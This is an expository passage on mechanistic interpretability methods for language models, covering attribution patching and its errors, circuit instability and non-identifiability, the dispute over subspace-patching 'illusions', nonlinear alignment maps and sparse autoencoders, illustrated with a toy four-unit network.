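*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines probing with intervention in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which have roughly eight and seven billion weights. The probes predict whether patching in a given internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, so their labels are the results of interventions. Earlier states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranks a successful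 state above a failed one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen. The patching shows that some states can change the answer, and the probes show that those states differ from the others in a way a probe can detect. Testing whether the model itself relies on that difference requires editing states along the probe's own direction.

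## Gradients and attribution scores

Patching can show that a component affects the output, but each component needs its own run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025), exact testing takes two runs per connection per input, so testing every connection on 100 sentences would take about 6.5 million runs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that a gradient-based method scored the same connections, using 100 examples, in 1.6 seconds on one graphics card. However, the scores are estimates, and some are badly wrong.

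### Slopes, patches and paths

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per activation. Each slope gives the rate at which the output would change if that activation rose by a tiny amount. Training already depends on gradients, and standard software computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network. If M is the number of interest, such as the logit difference, and h_i is one activation, then

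sensitivity_i = ∂M/∂h_i

Attribution patching uses this slope to estimate what a patch would do. It multiplies the slope by the distance the patch would move the activation, from its present value h_i to its value h′_i in another run:

estimate_i = (h′_i − h_i) · ∂M/∂h_i

If the gradient of the output with respect to an activation is 2 and the activation changes by 0.5, the estimated change in the output is 1. This estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation, and becomes less accurate the more the relationship curves.

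Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a path. The path starts at a baseline h⁰, often all zeros, and runs straight to the actual activations h:

IG_i = (h_i − h⁰_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂h_i dα, with the slope taken at h⁰ + α(h − h⁰)

In practice, software averages the slopes at a few points. The scores for all the activations add up to the difference in M between the two ends of the path.

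The average helps when the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that corresponds to the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so an estimate based on that slope misses nearly all of the effect.

Attention heads saturate too. A head turns its relevance scores into weights that sum to 1, and when a token's weight is tiny, a small change in its score barely changes the weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after the score rises by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, a rise of that size (6.9) increases the weight by about 0.5, whereas a linear estimate from the gradient gives an increase of only 0.007.

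### The four-unit network at a = b = 1

When a and b are both 1, s is 2, and clipping holds y at 1. A small change in s does not change y, so all four gradients are zero. Attribution patching would therefore estimate zero effect for every patch to a hidden unit.

Integrated gradients here averages the slope of the output y as all four hidden units grow together from zero to their full values. At a fraction α of those values, s is 2α. y rises with s until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so its average slope with respect to s is one half. Multiplying this slope by each unit's weight in s (1, 1, 2 and −2) gives the third column below.

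| Unit | Gradient | Integrated gradient from zero | Exact drop in y when that unit alone is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The integrated gradients add up to 1, which is the output, but the two largest scores belong to h3 and h4, which carry only b and cancel on every input. This is partly due to the baseline. If the path starts from the activations at a = 0, b = 1, then h3 and h4 stay constant along it and score 0, while h1 and h2 keep their scores of one half. These scores are much more sensible, but the researcher got them by picking a baseline that differs from the input only in a.

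The scores also depend on the path. If h3 alone grows from zero while the others stay at 1, its integrated gradient is 1. The same procedure gives 0 for each of the others, so the scores match the last column exactly. Zhang and Wang point out that, in general, moving one component at a time recovers its exact patching effect, given enough steps. But this requires a separate path for every component, which they estimate would take 25 days on one graphics card for a single task in a model with eight billion weights. Moving all the components together takes little computing at any scale, but the scores then mix each component's own effect with its interactions with the others.

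### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Gradients were popular in image classification before anyone used them to find circuits. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer, and people used to judge these maps largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them more strictly by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrawing the maps at each stage.

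Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, barely changed even when no trained weights remained. Maps of the plain gradient did change, and integrated gradients fell somewhere in between. A bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost immediately. The bird remained recognisable because integrated gradients multiply a gradient by the input, so the input image is visible in the map whatever the gradients are.

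In another test, the researchers trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the true labels.

A map that looks the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone debug the trained network or explain what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Passing the test is weak evidence, since it shows only that the map depends on the weights.

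*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how far the failures generalise. It tested the methods on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed, highlighting the right object and giving clearly different maps for a random network. The 2018 result therefore depends partly on the images. Attribution-patching scores can be checked against exact patching, but nobody has a correct saliency map to check these methods against.

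### Errors in the straight-line estimate

Zhang and Wang made that check in language models with between 124 million and nine billion weights. They write the exact effect of moving an activation by δ as

exact effect = estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H, the Hessian, describes how each slope changes as the activations change, so the middle term measures the response's curvature along the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang found that most of this curvature comes from the rest of the network downstream of the patched component. Earlier corrections had targeted curvature inside the component. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04), and a correction based on the component's own curvature left errors above 750%.

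Their correction adds the middle term to the estimate. Software can calculate it with one extra backward pass, without ever writing out H. The same term gives a warning sign:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |estimate|)

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for concluding that they are wrong.

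The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of exact effects, on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects. The five-step version splits the patch into five smaller moves and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
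| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

On the indirect-object task, the five-step correction removes nearly all of the error in two of the three models. In Pythia-410M, the patches move activations so far that a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, the gains are modest in all three models, and errors of 40% or more remain. Zhang and Wang also report that the median error over all heads in Gemma-2-2B fell from 7.4% to 0.8%. But most heads matter little to any one task, so the median doesn't show how large the error is for the few heads a circuit depends on.

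For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 belongs to the indirect-object circuit. Its effect measured by exact patching is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at only 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would have dropped it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold, and the one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

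The one-step correction fails on the four-unit network. The network's clipping function is made of straight pieces, so at a = b = 1 its slope and curvature are both zero, and the correction adds nothing. Using five steps gives a better estimate of the drop in output when h3 is removed, 0.8 compared with the exact value of 1. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume smooth functions, which the language models they tested mostly use.

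### Circuits that move with the data

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the straight-line estimate to every connection in a network, averages the scores over a set of inputs, and keeps the highest-scoring connections as the circuit. EAP-IG is the same procedure with integrated gradients. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG performs best on average on a standard benchmark for finding circuits, so its weaknesses matter to much published work.

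Méloux and colleagues asked how much these circuits depend on which inputs are sampled. They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect typically varied from input to input by about half its average. This variation needn't be noise, since a connection may matter more in some sentences than in others. With EAP's estimates, the variation often exceeded the average.

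They then drew 100 new samples from the same data, with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.56 across all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task with published averages, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reached it.

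Settings made an even larger difference. On a task about which years come later, one configuration of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 connections in a version of Llama with a billion weights. Another configuration used the median score instead of the sum and patched in values from an altered input instead of averages. It found 10 connections, only three of which were among the 28. Yet both circuits disagreed with the full model on roughly 20% of inputs.

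Some of this instability comes from poor circuits. On indirect objects, the resampled Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of inputs, so it isn't surprising that they varied between samples. In GPT-2 small, where the circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of inputs, the index was 0.67. But poor circuits aren't the whole explanation. On the years task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the model on only 21% of inputs, and their index was still 0.42 or less.

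Wu, Tonin and Cevher's *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traces part of the problem to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the activation's total change, as if the activation changed at a constant rate as the input shifted. The paper's variant, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step along the path by the activation's actual change over that step. Across samples of 1,000 sentences, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

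A better formula did not remove the effect of wording. When Wu and colleagues scored sentences one by one in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing had a fairly small effect, with an average index of 0.80, but they did not test paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. A circuit averaged over many sentence patterns may therefore combine several circuits that the model uses separately.

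### Choosing what to test

Attribution scores are good for choosing which components to test exactly. Uncorrected attribution patching ranked 19 of GPT-2's top 20 heads for identifying indirect objects among its own top 20, and a researcher can quickly patch 20 heads exactly. Those exact tests rule out components that scored too high, but they miss any that scored too low to be tested, such as head 11 in layer 4.

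Some exact tests should therefore go to low scorers. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. The method exactly patches a small sample of components, drawn evenly from high and low scorers, and shifts all the untested estimates by the sample's median error. The remaining tests go to the highest scorers. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test only the highest scorers.

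Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for individual components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. In the four-unit network at a = b = 1, exact testing shows that h3 is the only unit whose removal changes the output. A circuit containing only h3 gives the right answer on that input, but it computes y = b and is wrong whenever a and b differ.

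## Why several circuits and algorithms can fit the same network

One more test input is enough to expose the circuit containing only h3. Other circuits pass on every possible input and still disagree with each other. There are 16 ways to choose which hidden units of the four-unit network to keep. With the remaining units set to zero, six of these choices reproduce y = a on all four inputs:

- h1
- h2
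- h1 and h2
- h1, h3 and h4
- h2, h3 and h4
- all four units

The other ten fail because they include neither h1 nor h2, or because they keep only one of h3 and h4. Two of the six, h1 alone and h2 alone, are minimal, meaning that no unit can be dropped. A researcher who searched for the smallest circuit would report one of these, although the intact network adds both h1 and h2 into s.

The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 rules out four of the six circuits, leaving the whole network and the pair h1 and h2. Both also pass the tests for faithfulness and minimality, so the three criteria together don't identify a single circuit.

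### Circuit first or algorithm first

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the term to interpretability. An explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same standards. They sort the field's methods into two strategies:

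- **Where-then-what:** find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. The study of indirect objects in GPT-2 worked this way.
- **What-then-where:** propose an algorithm, then search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables.

Either strategy could produce several locations or several algorithms, so an explanation could fail to be unique in four ways. To check all four, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

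They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in the surviving circuits as a logic gate. Some neurons can be read as more than one gate. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(a + b), where a and b are each 0 or 1, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If everything above 0 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if only 2 counts as "on", it is an AND gate. They counted an interpretation as valid if every neuron's gate was consistent with the gates feeding into it.

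The algorithm-first strategy was to take two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and search all groups of neurons for ones that might encode each algorithm's intermediate values.

| Question | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the computation? | Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Valid readings of its neurons as gates | 535.8 per circuit on average |
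| Which algorithm matches the network? | Algorithms with a perfect match | Both of the two tested |
| Where is a given algorithm? | Perfect minimal matches | 159 across the two algorithms |

Altogether, this one network has more than 45,000 explanations that meet the field's standards. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches grew from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit counts are too low, because they include only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

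Networks that had to compute several gates at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one either.

Some of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as incompatible, so h1 and h2 provide two incompatible explanations of the four-unit network, but anyone who knew about both would just say that the network has a spare copy. A neuron that passes as both an AND gate and an OR gate is harder to explain away, because these are different accounts of what the network computes.

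The networks were tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and listed the circuits in its last few layers, which are only three neurons wide. They found 3,209 that worked. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### When an algorithm counts as a match

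Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, such as a neural network. Besides matching the network's outputs, the algorithm must have variables that correspond to parts of the network, and changing a variable must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part. An alignment map specifies which parts correspond to which variables.

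Researchers usually test whether an algorithm fits a network with interchange interventions, which are activation patches whose result the algorithm predicts. They pick a base input and a source input, then run the algorithm on the base while giving one variable the value it has on the source. Then they make the corresponding patch in the network. Interchange accuracy is the share of tests in which the two outputs match.

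Suppose the proposed algorithm is "copy a into a variable m, then output m", and m corresponds to h1. Patching h1 can switch y on but cannot switch it off, because h2 keeps it on. The algorithm's prediction therefore fails whenever the base has a = 1 and the source has a = 0. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, accuracy is 75% with this mapping and 100% if m corresponds to h1 and h2 together, so this test detects an error that zero ablation misses.

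A variable need not sit in whole neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions each variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of the coordinates to each variable.
3. Swap those coordinates between a base run and a source run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
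4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure interchange accuracy on pairs of inputs that the search has not used.

More than one direction can get a perfect score. In the four-unit network, both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 2, −2) score 100% for the algorithm above. Suppose the base is a = b = 0 and the source is a = b = 1. Patching along the second direction changes the hidden units from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, −0.4). This raises s to 2, the correct value, but 1.6 of that comes from h3 and h4, which carry no information about a. The patch also makes h4 negative, which is impossible for a ReLU unit in normal operation.

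### A direction assembled from two others

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a patch of this kind can create the variable it seems to find. For a direction v of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

patched activations = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the readings along v on the two inputs. The patch does something only if the readings differ and if later parts of the network respond to a change along v. One would like both to be true because v carries a variable that the network uses. But v can get each property from a different place:

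v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but the later weights don't carry that difference to the output. Changing the activation along the dormant direction could change the output, but its value is the same on every normal input. Patching along either direction alone therefore has no effect. Patching along their sum can change the output, because the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction now also shifts the activation along the dormant one.

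The four-unit network contains an exact case. The sum h3 + h4 equals 2b, so it carries b, but raising both units equally leaves s unchanged. The difference h3 − h4 is 0 on every input, though any change to it would change s by twice as much. Adding the two directions gives h3 alone:

(0, 0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (0, 0, 2, 0)

If a researcher patches h3 between inputs with different values of b, y always ends up equal to the source's b, whatever a is. The researcher would report perfect evidence that h3 stores b and that y copies it, even though the network's output never depends on b. Patching h3 and h4 together shows the error, because y then doesn't change.

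Makelov and colleagues found a noisier version of this problem in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search for a single direction that carries the S-inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name. They searched first in the neurons of layer 8, which the original study had found to contribute little, and then in the residual stream just after them. The problem is likely to occur in GPT-2's neuron blocks because each has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output.

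The table shows how much the logit difference between the two names falls, on average, when a patch swaps the position signal. A fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. For the residual stream, "later weights" means the weights the name movers use to read it.

| What the researchers patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
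|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights respond to | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that later weights ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

The direction in the neurons loses most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, and patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream behaves as a genuine variable should. It is also similar to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS found a direction at both sites, but the further tests supported only the one in the residual stream.

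The same argument may explain why editing a fact can work even in a layer that does not seem to store it. Other researchers had noticed this with ROME, a method that makes a small change to one layer's weights so that a model will, for instance, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues approximated many of these edits with interventions along a single direction. The interventions stopped working once they removed the part of the direction that later weights map to zero. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

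### The dispute over the word "illusion"

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the developers of DAS, agrees that such directions are common but rejects the label "illusion". It argues that a network's activations vary with its inputs along only some directions, and that there is no reason why these should exclude directions that later weights ignore. Ordinary patches of whole neurons also involve both kinds of direction. On this view, a good method ought to discover dormant pathways because they are facts about the network.

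They also argued that the test for illusions rejects good directions. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3. The output equals x, and h3 carries it there. The part of h3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part from an input of 5 into an input of 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching h3 itself raises it to 5. The effect is 80% smaller, so the test would class h3 as an illusion.

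This calculation depends on the length of the vector, which is only 0.45. The patching formula requires length 1, and with the vector rescaled the output is 5, so h3 passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would worsen the result for h3, but the formula gives the opposite result. Their broader objection still holds in a different form, because h1 + h2, the supposedly illusory direction in the toy network, also passes the rescaled test. With one output, the weights respond to only one direction, and every patch that the decomposition doesn't eliminate ends up along it. The rescaled test does give the right answers in the four-unit network, where h3 loses its apparent control over y and (1, 1, 0, 0) keeps its effect.

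Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units exchanges the "faithful" and "illusory" directions. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has two equally valid descriptions. In GPT-2, however, such a rotation would have to mix one layer's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. These are separate components, so there is more reason to treat one description as correct.

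Wu and colleagues also criticized the experiments. Patching the direction in GPT-2's neurons made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases. They routinely see much higher rates, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca, so they interpreted 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can also reflect very little change in the model's output. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%.

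The arithmetic is right, but GPT-2 strongly favours the right name on these sentences. Its average logit difference amounts to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would reduce the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Several components contribute to this circuit's output, so a shift of that size from one direction is a real effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way need only match an algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer, and any model that answers correctly trivially matches that algorithm. The indirect-object experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

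Wu and colleagues also objected that an analysis of how activations are spread along the two parts of the direction is only correlational. The objection is fair, but the main evidence in the paper they criticized comes from patching those parts.

When they repeated the indirect-object experiment, they got nearly the same numbers, with an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neurons. Geiger later co-authored the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version keeps the word "illusion" but attributes the illusion to "naïve approaches" to patching, and adds that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

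The two sides agree on where GPT-2 keeps the position signal and that dormant pathways exist, but they disagree about what a successful patch along such a pathway shows. The patch proves that the direction can control the output. It doesn't prove that the network normally uses the direction, and here Makelov and colleagues have the better argument, because in the four-unit network a patch can give b complete control over an output that doesn't normally depend on it. Patching the whole component and removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output are easy checks, and a paper that claims the network normally uses a direction should report both.

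### Alignment maps that solve the task themselves

DAS allows only rotations, which assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Causal abstraction itself does not require this, and some features appear to be stored in more complicated ways. It seems natural to allow curved, nonlinear maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test empty. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

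- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption means that the whole input can always be recovered from a layer's activations, so a powerful enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. The third means that the map can always convert the result back into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only supplies the input and produces the output.

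A roundabout algorithm for the hidden layer of the four-unit network computes c = a XOR b and then outputs c XOR b, which is just a. A nonlinear map can read a and b from the hidden units, compute c, accept a replacement value for c, and write back the hidden-unit values for a = c XOR b. With this map, every interchange test succeeds, although no part of the network computes XOR.

No linear map can do this. Starting from a = b = 0, patching c from the input (1, 0) must raise s by at least 1, and so must patching it from (0, 1). The effects of a linear patch add up, so patching from (1, 1) would raise s by at least 2 and make y equal to 1, but the algorithm outputs 0 in that case.

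Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia, a family of language models, using the indirect-object task and an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that give the right answers. In the model with 410 million weights, the most complex map matched almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

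The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In a separate experiment on comparing pairs of inputs, the nonlinear maps never got above about 50% for one of the three algorithms, perhaps because they were still too small. The maps for the indirect-object task failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, because they had fitted the names in the training sentences.

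Powerful probes raise the same difficulty. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the trivial result, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their results favour that assumption, but say they cannot formally explain why. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may be learning some of the task too. Testing on new names or other unseen inputs seems a better safeguard than any fixed limit on complexity, because it shows whether the match holds beyond the cases used to find it.

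### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Circuits that look different can work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, producing D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers varied only how common the words and word pieces were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes connections one by one if patching shows that they make little difference. Three runs per model in each condition gave 75 circuits.

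The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this does not show that the models have separate mechanisms for common and rare words. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. The connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal states between bands caused no reliable change. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits, so the search itself produced much of the variation.

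A negative result like this might only mean that the tests are too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. It could still miss an advantage smaller than one to three percentage points, and it did not examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

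When scoring a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, rather than only the connections that the search selected. This practice has raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hidden differences between circuits.

These findings make the large counts in the XOR network less worrying, because many circuits may be different samples from one redundant mechanism. The more serious half of the problem remains, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared locations and did not ask whether two different algorithms could describe the same circuit equally well. They also warn against treating any single discovered circuit as *the* mechanism, and advise repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs. Repeating the search helps only if the runs vary in some relevant way. In the four-unit network, a search that always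 deletes h1 first would return h2 every time.

### Explanations judged by their use

Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or makes it possible to control. They cite as an example the reply by Wu and colleagues, which defends DAS partly on the grounds that the directions DAS finds are useful for prediction and control. Physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics use different terms but predict the same experimental results.

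Two circuits that explain the same network are comparable to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics only if they make the same predictions. The two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, but two circuits may match only on the inputs and ablations that someone has tried. A pragmatist therefore has to say which predictions matter. A direction that works through a dormant pathway may be adequate for steering a model on familiar prompts, but it is a much riskier guide to what the model will do after further training or after someone removes part of it.

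The nonlinear maps of Sutter and colleagues fail even by pragmatic standards, because they stop predicting when the names change. The circuit containing only h1 does better, since it predicts y correctly on every input the four-unit network can receive, and that may be all a user needs. But an engineer who relied on this circuit and deleted h1 to disable the behaviour would find that y still equals a.

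## Learned dictionaries and replacement models

Probes and alignment searches require a researcher to name a property in advance, and nobody can name everything a language model represents. In dictionary learning, a researcher first trains a second model to break the network's activations into a long list of directions, then works out which inputs activate each one. This can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for. But the second model learns these directions, so researchers need further evidence to show that the original network uses them in its computation.

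### The sparse autoencoder

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. To get less mixed units, they trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion recorded activation vectors.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of strengths f, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

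f = ReLU( W · (x − b) + c )

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

W holds the encoder's weights, b and c are biases, and d₁ to d_m are the directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts all of them to keep this total low:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths, which favours using few entries at a time. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer entries, by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

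Papers call the entries "latents" or "features". "Entry" is safer because the original network may not represent a matching feature. Bricken and colleagues took no firm position on whether networks are composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar entries in different networks inclined them towards the first view. They deliberately used a weak encoder because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. Researchers have the same worry about powerful probes.

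The loss does not depend on how the network uses its activations. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an entry's effects on the output can then serve as an independent check. It also means that an accurate dictionary for the four-unit network's hidden layer has to describe b, which changes the activations but never the output.

### How sparsity can invent an entry

When a and b are both 1, the hidden units of the four-unit network are (1, 1, 1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for a and b has the directions (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. Each entry needs a strength of √2, so together they have an L1 penalty of 2.83 (taking λ as 1). A single entry for "a and b", with direction (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, rebuilds the same activations with a strength of 2, so its penalty is 2.

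The single entry gets a smaller penalty for the same reason that walking straight across a field is shorter than walking along two sides of it. This holds for any two features that occur together, unless they have the same direction. Penalising the number of active entries instead of their strengths also favours the single entry, since it replaces two.

An encoder can easily produce the cheaper description. It needs these three entries:

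- "a": √2 · ReLU(a − b)
- "b": √2 · ReLU(b − a)
- "a and b": 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

Reconstruction is perfect on all four inputs, and exactly one entry is active whenever the input isn't (0, 0). But the network doesn't compute the conjunction of a and b. The entry labelled "a" is also misleading, because it is inactive when both inputs are 1. Researchers call it feature absorption when a specific entry takes over cases that belong to a more general one.

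An intervention wouldn't expose the mistake. Removing the "a and b" entry when a = b = 1 changes y from 1 to 0, but only because it removes a along with b. The same thing happened when we deleted the direction of a probe that mixed a and b.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

If the four-unit dictionary had room for only two entries, it would have to keep a and b separate to rebuild every input. The invented entry appears when there is room for a third. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape using two entries at a time. A dictionary with nine can have an entry for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time.

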